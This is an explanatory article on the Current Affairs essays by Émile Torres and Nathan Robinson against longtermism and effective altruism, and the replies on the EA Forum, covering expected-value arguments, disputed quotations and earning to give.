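# Current Affairs against effective altruism and longtermism: the essays of Torres and Robinson, and the replies

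## The magazine, the movement and the two essays

Current Affairs is an American socialist magazine of politics and culture based in New Orleans. Its editor in chief is Nathan J. Robinson. In July 2021 the magazine published a long essay by the philosopher Émile P. Torres against longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In September 2022 it published a longer essay by Robinson against effective altruism (EA), the movement that brought longtermism to a wide public. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and act on them. Several of them replied to the essays, mostly on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board. In May 2023 the magazine published a conversation between Robinson and Torres about the ideas they had criticized.

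Robinson, a socialist and supporter of animal rights, had run the magazine for six years when he wrote *Defective Altruism* (2022). He first heard of EA around 2013, through a simple pitch that people have a duty to relieve suffering and that many charities never check whether they relieve any. He found this "rather compelling", but the wish to settle moral questions by arithmetic put him off. In 2022 he wrote that much of what the movement added to beliefs he already held was offensive or bizarre.

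Torres had closer ties to the ideas they attacked. Their book *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017) is an introduction to existential risks, with a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees. For part of 2019 they held a visiting post at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*. Torres's July 2021 essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, opens with a remark about climate change by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Cambridge centre. In a second essay that year, for the online magazine Aeon, Torres described themself as a former longtermist who had published a whole book defending the general idea. Both essays were published under the name Phil Torres, and the early replies use that name and "he". The Nation, which published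 an article by Torres on merging with AI in July 2026, uses "they" on its author page *Émile Torres*.

### From the drowning child to the far future

EA's reasoning goes back to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. In a paper of the early 1970s, Singer imagined someone in good clothes who sees a small child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost anyone would wade in and ruin the clothes. Singer then asked whether it matters that the child is nearby. If it doesn't, a person who would wade in should also give up some luxuries and send the money to charities that save children in other countries. Torres and Robinson retold the argument in their 2023 conversation, *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*. Robinson stressed that the argument appeals to consistency, because Singer takes a principle that people already hold and derives from it duties they had not noticed.

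The pond argument leaves open which charity should get the money. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which examines charities and recommends those with good evidence of results. In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income. Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, later founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012, as Liberties' *Money, Justice, and Effective Altruism* recounts. Comparing charities gave some unexpected results, including a poor rating for disaster relief. Effective altruists recommend that donors move gifts from disaster relief to anti-malarial bed nets, because the nets save more lives for the same money.

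80,000 Hours, named for roughly the number of hours in a working life, asked the same question about careers. One of its early answers was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, as when a corporate lawyer sends most of her salary to a malaria charity. The argument for this relies on replaceability, the idea that your impact in a job is the difference between what you do and what the employer's next choice would have done. If a capable lawyer turns down a post as a public defender, another capable lawyer will probably take it, so on this reasoning she would have changed little by accepting. Robinson once heard a graduate student make exactly this argument to a law student, who became angry. He tells the story in both his Current Affairs essay and the interview.

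Effective altruists choose among causes by asking how large a problem is, how much it would shrink with more work, and how neglected it is, meaning how little money and work it already receives. They treat neglectedness as a reason to work on a problem. 80,000 Hours, for example, ranked climate change below its top causes partly because the world was probably already spending more than $640 billion a year on it. Critics on the left complain that the movement overlooks systemic change. They mean changes to laws, institutions or the economic system, such as a new tax on Wall Street incomes, as opposed to help given within them, such as a trader's donation to charity.

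Utilitarianism and expected value come up throughout the dispute. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian with enough medicine to cure either one friend or two equally sick strangers would, other things being equal, cure the strangers. Torres granted in the interview that a person can be an effective altruist without being a utilitarian, but had no doubt that the theory had influenced the movement. Expected value is used to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and no other effect has an expected value of 100 lives, twice that of a project certain to save 50.

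Longtermism extends Singer's argument about distance to time. Robinson summarizes it by asking, after the question about the pond, why a child born a thousand or a million years from now shouldn't count equally if a child far away does. Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, set out the premises in a reply to Torres, which Torres reprinted with comments in *A Harmful Idea*: future people have moral worth, there could be very many of them, and what people do today can affect how well their lives go. A donor who funds the early detection of new pathogens largely so that later generations get to live is acting on longtermist grounds.

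Strong longtermism is the further claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our choices today. A strong longtermist choosing between a malaria charity and a programme against engineered pandemics would first ask which does more for people many centuries from now, and would give much less weight to the lives saved this decade. The reason is the number of people who could live in the future. Humans have existed for some 300,000 years, the Earth may stay habitable for nearly a billion more years, and people might also live elsewhere in space.

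"Future people matter" can mean two things. It can mean that if people are alive in 5,000 years, they should not have to cope with this century's nuclear waste, which Torres accepts. It can also mean that there is a moral reason to bring more happy people into existence, as the total view implies. On that view, a population is better the more total well-being it contains, so ten billion happy people are better than eight billion equally happy ones. Torres called Balwit's definition "very misleading" because a newcomer would take it to mean only the first claim, while the writers Torres had in mind also meant the second. Balwit replied that longtermists disagree about ethics and that someone can be a longtermist without accepting the total view or any form of utilitarianism.

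The size of the future also explains why longtermists focus on existential risk, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2002, three years before he founded the Future of Humanity Institute. It means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but one that killed most people would not be if the survivors could rebuild. Many longtermists came to think that the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe was artificial intelligence more capable than its makers. By 2022, as Robinson reported in Current Affairs, 80,000 Hours listed AI as its top priority, and Karnofsky had turned from helping the poor to AI because he thought the stakes were "just that high".

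The movement had begun by funding malaria nets, and by then it was also funding work on machines that did not yet exist. Donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, though Robinson observed that most of this appeared to be pledges from the same few billionaires.

### The essays and the answers

Torres had criticised longtermism before the Current Affairs essay, in a short book on whether the great tragedies of history were "mere ripples", Bostrom's phrase. Haydn Belfield (2021) replied to the book on the EA Forum on 8 March, in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*. Belfield conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were valid, but argued that newer statements of longtermism, above all Ord's book *The Precipice*, did not share the faults.

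Torres's July essay in Current Affairs took the attack to a general readership. Torres argued that longtermism goes far beyond care for future generations, because it makes fulfilling humanity's "potential" in the cosmos matter more than the suffering of people alive now. Torres also argued that leaders who took this ranking seriously would have a moral excuse to neglect climate change and global poverty, and perhaps to commit atrocities. The argument about the ranking rests on calculations of the number of future lives, while the warning about leaders depends on how people might use those calculations.

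Torres wrote that people deserve equal concern whenever they live, "whether today, next year, or in a couple billion years", and that the present generation should make sacrifices for those who come after. They advised readers to care about the long term without being longtermists. In the later reply to Balwit, however, they accepted the label for themself, so long as it did not commit them to the kind of longtermism they found in Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and MacAskill's co-author Hilary Greaves.

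Effective altruists first discussed the essay in an EA Forum thread, *Phil Torres' article*. The person who started it hoped to learn from serious criticism, but most commenters thought the essay misleading. Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar whom Torres had quoted, complained there that Torres had again made him look like an opponent of longtermism. One participant quoted advice from Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who preferred explaining his own views more clearly to answering critics directly. Another pointed out that the forum's moderators had banned Torres for a year over Torres's conduct in an earlier discussion.

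In October 2021 Torres made the same case again in the Aeon essay. Balwit then wrote a long reply to both pieces on the EA Forum, dealing mainly with the Aeon essay because it was more comprehensive. She accused Torres of misdescribing longtermism and cutting quotations short. Torres responded by reproducing her text and inserting objections between its paragraphs. One objection was that Balwit was defending her boss, since Bostrom ran the institute where she worked.

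Robinson's essay followed in Current Affairs in September 2022 and had a much wider target. He argued that EA rests on a repugnant utilitarian philosophy and turns young idealists towards private giving, lucrative careers and imaginary dangers when they could be joining mass movements. He concluded that socialism is the effective altruism that already exists, and that those who want to do good should "ditch EA for good" and help to build the left. For the philosophical part, he relied on the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's *Why I am not an effective altruist* (2022), although Hoel, unlike Robinson, likes most of what effective altruists do in practice. Robinson later added a note on the fall of the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's richest supporters.

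Robinson drew on Torres for much of his account of longtermism, but he rejected more of EA. Torres's 2021 essay criticised one school of thought within EA, and in the 2023 interview Torres still found something appealing, even worth applauding, in the movement's original spirit. Robinson wanted readers to leave the movement altogether, including its work on malaria nets. The two also differ about future people. Robinson wrote in a footnote that equal concern for everyone in all times and places is open to challenge, because people have special obligations to their neighbours and fellow citizens. He also attached no great importance to preventing extinction as such: "Let the manatees have the planet, I say!" His essay therefore rejects longtermism more thoroughly than Torres's, which does not challenge the premise of equal concern.

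Robinson drew less detailed replies than Torres did, and nobody on the EA Forum answered him point by point as Balwit answered Torres. The main forum thread, *Defective altruism article in Current Affairs Magazine*, opens with a post that calls the essay a "polemic" written from a bias towards socialism, then picks out a few points as worth attention, such as how a low ranking for climate change must sound to people in countries with floods and failed crops. One substantial comment defends earning to give. When someone started a second thread to ask for specific rebuttals, a reader linked to a post by a philosophy student who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog.

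The magazine returned to the subject in May 2023 with an edited transcript of Robinson's podcast interview with Torres. Robinson worried that he and Torres agreed too much to be useful to a newcomer, so he began by asking Torres to make the best pitch for EA before they criticised it. He called himself a "lowercase" effective altruist, meaning that he cares about other people, tries to do it well, and is a socialist for that reason. He also pressed Torres on a question critics had raised, which was which premise is false if the strange conclusions follow from the premises. Torres answered that nobody can foresee the effects of present actions over millions of years, and that it is a mistake to see a catastrophe in possible people never being born.

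Robinson closed by proposing that the present generation deal with the problems in front of it. In a few generations, once those were solved, some people could take up the really long term. "I totally agree," said Torres, though in 2021 Torres had asked for sacrifices on behalf of people hundreds or thousands of years away. The two positions differ little in practice, since both writers make climate change a high priority now.

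## Torres's argument that longtermism is dangerous, and the replies

Torres's argument in Current Affairs starts from two longtermist claims: the future could hold vastly more people than the present, and bringing a happy person into existence is morally like saving someone already alive. Together they imply that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs a great many present lives. Torres argues that a powerful person who believed this could excuse almost any atrocity that seemed to make extinction less likely. Torres takes the claims about value from longtermist philosophers' own papers.

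### The sums

Greaves and MacAskill give the simplest calculation. They suppose that "only" 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) people are still to live. Cutting the risk of near-term extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then adds 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives in expectation, so they call the cut equivalent in value to saving a million lives.

Torres turns this into a choice between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ unborn people will one day exist. Torres writes that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin. The example leaves out that avoiding extinction also saves the people alive now, but this hardly matters here, because reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves only about 80 of the roughly eight billion people alive, in expectation. Nearly all the value of the second button lies in people who do not yet exist,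 so anyone who gives that value no weight will press the first.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), starts with the Earth alone. A billion people living here for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. He then allows for minds running on computers, which raises the estimate to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Torres prints 10⁵⁴ as a number of conscious beings rather than years. Bostrom gives this larger estimate a 1 percent chance of being correct and considers cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰.

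| Sum | Future lives | Chance that the figure is right | Cut in risk | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | 10¹⁴ | taken as given | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁶ |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10¹⁶ | taken as given | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Bostrom, minds on computers, as Torres prints the inputs | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³² |
| Bostrom, minds on computers, with his own inputs | 10⁵² | 10⁻² | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ |

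Bostrom's answer is a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his inputs give ten billion times as many. Torres repeated the answer without noting that, with 10⁵⁴ lives, it should have been a trillion times larger. Neither error helps longtermists against Torres, since correcting the sum makes the conclusion more extreme. A more damaging objection is that the inputs are too high. Thorstad's series of blog posts, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, opens with Bostrom's Earth-only passage and aims to show how such estimates become inflated.

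Belfield, replying to Torres's earlier short book, objected that longtermists do not need such tiny probabilities. Ord puts the existential risk this century at about one in six, and Belfield thought that the right policies, such as robust arms control, might cut it by 1 to 10 percent. A longtermist posting as jtm answered that donors can't buy an arms control regime, but can spend perhaps $50 million to make such a regime 1 to 5 percent more likely. jtm wrote that accepting longtermism means accepting the trade Torres describes, unless $10 million buys much more than a 0.001 percent cut in risk.

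That threshold is still a thousand times the cut in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a cut of 0.001 percentage points would save 80,000 present lives in expectation, and a donor who believed the figure could justify the ten million dollars without counting future people. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, another forum post, makes the related point that much of the disagreement over such spending can come from different estimates of the risk, and of what money can do about it, rather than from different views about future people. Torres's two buttons force a choice because the cut in risk is so small.

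### The disputed quotations

Balwit had published her reply, *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, by 28 December 2021, when another forum post linked to it. She signs only as "ab", but commenters call her Avital. She first complained of selective quotation.

According to Torres, Bostrom's framework implies that "priority number one, two, three, and four should … be to reduce existential risk". Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and he was working out what that one theory implies. Balwit adds that Bostrom is not a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their outcomes alone). Bostrom then asks what follows if our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist. He answers that, on one set of assumptions, existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

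Even so, Torres did not invent the ranking. Bostrom himself wrote in his 2013 paper that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. But he called the resulting rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb at best, because there are other moral ends. Torres also quotes Bostrom's remark about not frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", which is as harsh in the original as in the quotation.

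Context matters more for "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", which Bostrom uses in *The Future of Humanity* to describe a collapse of global civilization from which humanity could recover. Torres leaves out the next sentence, in which Bostrom writes that perhaps we should view both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". That sentence undercuts Torres's reading that, if billions died in a climate catastrophe but civilization survived, longtermists "shouldn't be too concerned". But Bostrom did think extinction would be far worse than any disaster so far. His 2013 paper includes a graph of world population on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show.

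The most bitter dispute is over a paragraph in philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead wrote that rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so it now seemed to him "substantially more important" to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal. Torres quotes the whole passage, concludes that Beckstead wants us to care more about people in rich countries, and links the view to white supremacy. Torres uses that term as critical race theory does, to mean a system that preserves the advantages of colonial privilege.

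Balwit replies that Beckstead gave the two lives the same intrinsic worth and that they differed only in their knock-on effects. A donation also goes further in a poor country, so other things are not equal. In the comments on Belfield's post, Julia Wise, who corresponded with Beckstead around the time he was writing the thesis, recalled that he gave a tenth of his graduate stipend to global poverty charities. Sean_o_h, a co-director of the Cambridge centre, applied the reasoning to the 12th century, when it might have favoured someone in what is now Turkey over someone in war-ravaged Britain. Even so, jtm found the passage "very objectionable", and Sean_o_h granted that one could reasonably call it thoughtless.

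Torres is right that strong longtermism ranks saving lives in rich countries above saving lives in poor ones if the claim about knock-on effects is true. But the ranking would change if countries' wealth and innovation changed, and Beckstead's own giving favoured poor countries. The words quoted from Greaves do not support Torres's further claim that she "explicitly endorsed" the view. She said that there is a clear place for giving to the global poor, but that "something else may be better still". She did not say that this was saving lives in rich countries.

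Torres cites Häggström's fear that political leaders might take Bostrom's calculations seriously, but the Current Affairs essay doesn't mention that Häggström supports longtermism. A commenter in the forum thread *Phil Torres' article* explained that Häggström had offered the example to show how not to do longtermism. Häggström confirmed this and wrote that he had corresponded with Torres about the problem at length in 2020, without effect. In Aeon, Torres did mention that Häggström mostly speaks well of longtermism, but called this perplexing. The omission in Current Affairs misrepresents Häggström, though his support for longtermism doesn't weaken his warning about politicians.

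Torres also quoted Greaves and MacAskill as saying that, in evaluating actions, we can often "simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years. A user in the same thread urged them to revise this, fearing that someone might one day read it as a licence for atrocities. Another user then pointed out that they had already dropped it from the revised version of their paper. The deletion removes an inflammatory sentence but does not affect the calculation about 10¹⁴ lives, which supports much the same ranking.

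### Whether it is a loss if people never exist

Torres says that humanity's "potential", as longtermists use the word, involves subjugating nature, maximizing economic productivity, replacing humans with posthumans, and filling space with simulated minds. Balwit answers that the word refers to the billions of people who would never get to live if humanity died out. Some longtermists hope for a future like the one Torres describes and others do not, but she writes that they all want to avoid extinction and any irreversible "lock-in", such as a totalitarian state that no one could overthrow, so that later generations can choose for themselves. Belfield points to Ord's proposal of a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would work out its values before remaking itself or settling much of space. Humanity might then decide to remain as it is and stay on Earth.

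This fits Ord better than Bostrom. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom says that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it survived but never reached "technological maturity", which he defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. By that definition, a world of contented farmers who lived peacefully for a billion years would be an existential catastrophe. Torres's phrases about nature and productivity therefore have a basis in Bostrom's paper. Balwit reads Bostrom more accurately than Torres does on posthumans, because Bostrom's concern is that humanity might permanently lose the option of changing its biology.

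As Balwit said, longtermists need not be utilitarians, and she is not one herself. Bostrom's sums rely on weaker assumptions than utilitarianism. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life is lived or whether the person already exists. Someone can accept all this and also believe in rights that no one may violate for the sake of a better outcome. Balwit's point therefore affects what a longtermist may do because of the sums, but not the sums themselves.

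The two sides disagree mainly about whether a life not yet begun counts the same as one under way. Balwit asks the reader to imagine that everyone on Earth turns out to be sterile. Besides the grief of those who wanted children, she sees a loss in nobody being left to laugh at a joke or listen to music. She also cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors' descendants could have almost all of human history ahead of them.

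Neither Torres nor Robinson sees tragedy in people never being born, and Robinson was happy for the manatees to have the planet. One commenter on Balwit's post, who agreed with much of it, denied that the absence of future people makes extinction any worse and asked her to present the claim as her own view. Another of Balwit's examples, an asteroid due in 200 years, does not test that claim, because the asteroid would kill people who exist by then, and someone who shares Torres's view can want to deflect it. The sterility case is a better test because nobody dies early in it.

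David Mathers, another commenter, thought that saving a life is obviously more important than creating one, and that this is a very strong objection to the total view. A longtermist replied that every theory about the value of populations has consequences that are hard to accept, and repeated Balwit's point that longtermism does not depend on the total view. But a third participant observed that the most popular arguments for preventing extinction do rely on the value of the future lives that extinction would prevent.

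The strength of the objection depends on how much less creating a life counts than saving one. If it counts a thousandth as much, Greaves and MacAskill's million lives are equivalent to saving a thousand, and Torres's first button is clearly the better choice. Bostrom's 10³⁰ lives are equivalent to saving 10²⁷, which still outweighs everyone alive. To reject an argument based on a number that large, a critic has to hold that creating happy people adds nothing, that the value of extra lives has a ceiling, or that such small probabilities should not guide action. Torres holds that creating happy people adds nothing. But most people think it wrong to create a child who will only suffer, and it is not obvious why future misery should count if future happiness does not.

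### Limits on what a longtermist may do

Torres fears a leader who acts on longtermist calculations, even if the calculations are right. Balwit grants that utopian ideologies have led to some of the worst atrocities in recent history, and calls it an open question whether longtermism is more prone to this than other ideologies. She thinks that longtermists are unusually careful in practice. Many give to charity or avoid meat, and their organisations publish warnings against doing harm for good ends. Bostrom was among the first longtermists to warn against acting on expected value alone. Philosophers have written several papers on fanaticism, the problem that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh every ordinary good. Longtermists also stress moral uncertainty, which means giving weight to several moral theories when unsure which is right.

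The good character of present longtermists is weak evidence of how a future ruler would act. Longtermism itself sets one limit because, as a user in the forum thread put it, atrocities do not improve the long-term future. But that limit depends on the facts of each case, and a ruler convinced that one massacre would prevent extinction would see an exception. Belfield's answer on mass surveillance, which Bostrom had explored as a defence against individuals with very destructive technology, also depends on the facts. Belfield argues that the main danger comes from states and large companies, so watching everyone would not be worth it. If small groups became more dangerous, the conclusion could change. To the charge that longtermism justifies mass murder, Belfield replies that all consequentialist theories face this objection and that other moral views would sometimes permit the killing too.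 This reply extends the problem to other theories but does not solve it.

The firmer limits come from outside the expected-value calculation. A longtermist can accept a rule against killing the innocent, but that rule belongs to a theory of rights. It has to be absolute or nearly so, because 10³⁰ lives would outweigh a rule that merely counted heavily. Moral uncertainty is a less dependable limit. A commenter on Balwit's post noted that, under some ways of weighing theories against each other, the total view determines what even people who doubt it should do. Refusing to act on minute probabilities would block the atrocity, but it would also remove the argument that the tiniest cuts in risk are worth more than billions of lives.

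A theory of what matters can reasonably need a separate account of which means are permissible. Balwit's longtermism, which treats the far future as one key priority, leaves more room for such an account than strong longtermism does. Torres acknowledged that some longtermists had recently proposed constraints, but pointed out that Bostrom wanted to keep preemptive violence and global surveillance as options. Balwit had drafted a section on surveillance and preemptive war, but she cut it for length and offered to send it to anyone who asked. Her published reply therefore does not address Torres's most concrete evidence.

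Torres names no leader who has harmed anyone on longtermist grounds. One participant in the forum thread argued that the conflict rarely arises, because preventing pandemics and nuclear war is plausibly a good use of money even for the sake of people alive today. The same participant guessed that longtermists would abandon the theory if they faced a real conflict. Another replied that in that case either longtermists do not act on their theory, or the conflicts exist and nobody admits them, and that both would be serious problems for a movement built on reasoning and evidence.

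### The claims about dissent

Torres found the treatment of critics "even more chilling" than the risk of atrocities. Torres wrote in Current Affairs that three colleagues had withdrawn from joint projects under pressure from longtermists after Torres self-published a short critique. The philosopher Simon Knutsson reported fearing for his safety after criticizing Bostrom. Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, said that he criticized an idea in a Facebook group and that within an hour someone had deleted his post and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism had phoned to tell him not to question the movement. Torres claimed to have heard several dozen such stories.

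The person who opened the forum thread did not recognize the description and thought effective altruists loved debate. Another user had seen nothing of the kind either, but declined to investigate, partly because Torres had misused Häggström's work and partly because it seemed "super unlikely" that people they knew would silence anyone. This is a reason to doubt Torres, but it does not answer Jenkins's account of a particular phone call. Under Balwit's post, some readers discussed how to answer Torres without drawing more people to the original essays. A committed longtermist objected that hiding criticism because the stakes are enormous is "the exact logic Torres is criticising".

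The comments on Belfield's post, written four months before the essay, show that Torres's collaborators faced some pressure. A user named Halstead, whom Torres had called a white supremacist, asked why researchers at the Cambridge centre were still working with Torres. Sean_o_h replied that he had shared his worries with those colleagues but left the decision to them, because a ban would violate academic freedom. Both men objected to how Torres treated people, but Sean_o_h said he valued criticism of longtermism. Torres does not name the three colleagues who withdrew, so outsiders cannot tell why they did.

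The same discussion led to Torres's own ban. Sean_o_h had written that Torres, perhaps not deliberately, misrepresented a short visit to the Cambridge centre as a job there. Torres swore at him, repeatedly called him a liar and asked how he still had a job. On 12 May 2021, two months before the Current Affairs essay appeared, the moderators banned Torres for a year. They judged that Sean_o_h's statements were open to interpretation but clearly not deliberate lies, and said that the ban had nothing to do with Torres's academic work, which others remained free to post and defend. They also warned Halstead for making accusations without evidence, though he later supplied evidence privately. The ban was still in force when Torres answered Balwit in January 2022, so Balwit posted the link to the answer on the forum herself.

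## Robinson's argument for socialism over effective altruism, and the replies

Most of Robinson's case against effective altruism doesn't depend on his objections to longtermism. He argues in Current Affairs that the movement's utilitarian origins force its members to either accept repugnant conclusions or hide them, and that a tax on Wall Street would do far more good than persuading a few bankers to give their money away.

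### Swallowing or diluting utilitarianism

Robinson takes the philosophical argument from Hoel. *Why I am not an effective altruist* compares utilitarianism to a poison that effective altruists can only swallow or dilute. Those who swallow it accept whatever the utilitarian calculation implies. Hoel's example is a surgeon who kills a healthy stranger and uses the organs to save five patients. The numbers are the same as when someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but few people who would divert the trolley approve of the surgeon. Those who dilute the poison add rules against such acts, and Hoel thinks that with enough rules, all that remains is advice to help humanity, which almost nobody disputes.

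Robinson adds that many effective altruists still hold the repugnant conclusions but avoid mentioning them. He points out that MacAskill once gave a talk advising people who wanted an ethical career to become bankers, and later said that giving the argument so much prominence may have been a mistake. 80,000 Hours also took down a careers quiz that had told Robinson to become a management consultant. This is weak evidence of concealment, since MacAskill's paper on the subject still states the argument in full, and Singer has been open about a much more shocking view, that parents should have the option of ending a disabled infant's life.

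Hoel argues that the sums go wrong because goods and evils do not all fit on one scale. He says no number of cured hiccups could justify feeding a little girl to sharks. Robinson changes the example and asks whether to feed a baby to sharks to make the deaths of a hundred other people less likely. Hoel's explanation does not cover this case, because there are lives on both sides. Anyone who still refuses needs a rule against killing the innocent, and an effective altruist can adopt that rule too.

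In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) defends a version of EA that includes such rules. He says its core is the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central projects. Chappell calls this view "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits", since someone who holds it need not give away everything, or kill one person to save five.

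This view is still more than a platitude, though Hoel and Robinson would call it diluted. Chappell cites the head of Oxfam GB, who said in 2016 that the charity should not work only in countries where schooling is cheap, because it would be abandoning children in places like South Sudan. Chappell imagines that Oxfam could educate either 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh for the same money. If it chooses South Sudan, 900 more children go without schooling. A reader who still sides with Oxfam, perhaps because the worst-off have a stronger claim, is rejecting something that effective altruists believe.

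Hoel is right that the movement's founders drew on utilitarian ideas, and the philosopher Alice Crary argues in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that effective altruists are often committed to judging acts by their outcomes. A commenter on Hoel's essay, quoted in *my lazy longtermism faq*, agreed that utilitarians are overrepresented among effective altruists but had the impression that most are not utilitarians. The commenter compared Hoel to a Buddhist who favours free markets but thinks he can't be a Republican because Christianity is false. Hoel's dilemma therefore applies to effective altruists who want to maximise the good without limits, but not to the movement as a whole.

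### What the law student would achieve

Robinson's story, in which a graduate student urged a law student to give up public defence, shows what replaceability implies in practice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate who could earn $150,000 a year and give away two-thirds of it. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, its grants in 2022–2024 saved a life for an average of $5,500 with malaria nets and $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine. At those prices, a corporate lawyer who earned and gave as much as MacAskill's graduate would donate $100,000 a year and save 18 to 25 lives.

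Suppose she would get a fair result for 100 clients a year as a public defender, and the next applicant would get one for 90. By taking the post, she helps ten more people. At the law firm, her replacement would do much the same legal work but probably give little to charity, so charities would not otherwise receive almost all of the money she donates. The argument is weaker if the public defender's office cannot fill the post without her, because all 100 clients would then lose their lawyer. Even then, choosing between the jobs requires comparing 100 fair results with the about 20 lives her donations would save.

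MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. He assumes that her donations would pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would happen without her (2 × 10 × 2 = 40). He also considers whether she might burn out, fail to get a lucrative job, or pick up her colleagues' values and stop giving. His remedies include a public pledge and a legally binding deed. Robinson doubts that people would keep up such giving for 30 years.

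One EA Forum commenter regretted that the movement's organisations had largely stopped defending earning to give. They thought the graduate student's argument was basically correct and pointed out that Current Affairs also uses resources and adds to climate change by printing and mailing thousands of magazines. Robinson presumably thinks the benefits outweigh the harm, and a stock trader who donates to malaria charities can say the same. But the commenter found it deeply unjust that an American lawyer's career choice can decide whether strangers die of malaria, and wished both sides would face the trade-offs. A reader in another thread dismissed Robinson's essay as the usual complaints about utilitarianism mixed with misunderstandings of economics.

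### Oil engineers and camp guards

Robinson fairly reports MacAskill's argument about working for a petrochemical company. In MacAskill's example, Sophie takes a well-paid engineering job at the company that someone else would otherwise have taken. MacAskill reasons that she makes climate change worse only if she causes more emissions than that person would have. As an altruist she might cause fewer, and her donations help people in the meantime. He concludes that the company's emissions are no reason for her to turn the job down.

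Robinson sees this as the outline of an argument for becoming a concentration camp guard. MacAskill calls that job "reprehensible" and the oil job merely "morally controversial", and Robinson finds the distinction unclear. MacAskill does give reasons for it, first that the moral objections to being a guard or a hit man are much stronger, independent of the consequences. He also doubts that a morally sensitive person could do such work, and expects that it would discredit earning to give. Later he argues that harm is easier to justify when it is an unintended side effect than when it is intended.

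Those reasons rule out working as a camp guard, but the replaceability argument alone does not. A guard who treated prisoners slightly better than his replacement would have, and donated his pay, would leave nobody worse off. MacAskill observes that reprehensible jobs are typically illegal, but the Nazi state employed its guards legally. Robinson overlooks much of MacAskill's answer, but he is right that someone who considers only who would otherwise do the job has no grounds for refusing it. Chappell avoids this problem by recommending earning to give only in jobs that are permissible in the first place.

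MacAskill also gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at his family's capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx. A socialist who admires Engels for this can object to particular employers, or to what effective altruists fund, but not to earning to give itself.

### Investing in the problem

Robinson also mocks a lecture on mission hedging called "Invest in Evil to Do More Good?" A charity that hedges this way buys shares that rise when the problem it works on gets worse, so that it has more money when money is most needed. A climate foundation might buy shares in oil companies, for instance.

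For example, such a foundation might have $10 million and think heavy and light use of fossil fuels equally likely. Each million dollars spent on climate work would do three units of good if use is heavy and one if it is light. Ordinary shares would be worth $10 million in either case. Oil shares would be worth $15 million if use is heavy and $5 million if it is light, which also averages $10 million.

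| Investment | Good done if use is heavy | Good done if use is light | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 20 |
| Oil shares | 15 × 3 = 45 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 25 |

In general, if R is what the investment is worth and V is the good each dollar does, the expected good is E[R] × E[V] + Cov(R, V). The covariance is positive when the investment pays out most in situations where a dollar does most good. Here it accounts for the five extra units.

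The hedge fails if money can achieve less once the problem is severe. If each million did one unit of good when oil use was heavy and three when it was light, oil shares would produce 15 units of good and ordinary shares 20. The foundation must also be confident that its investment does not help the oil companies much. The lecturer claims only that the strategy works "under certain conditions".

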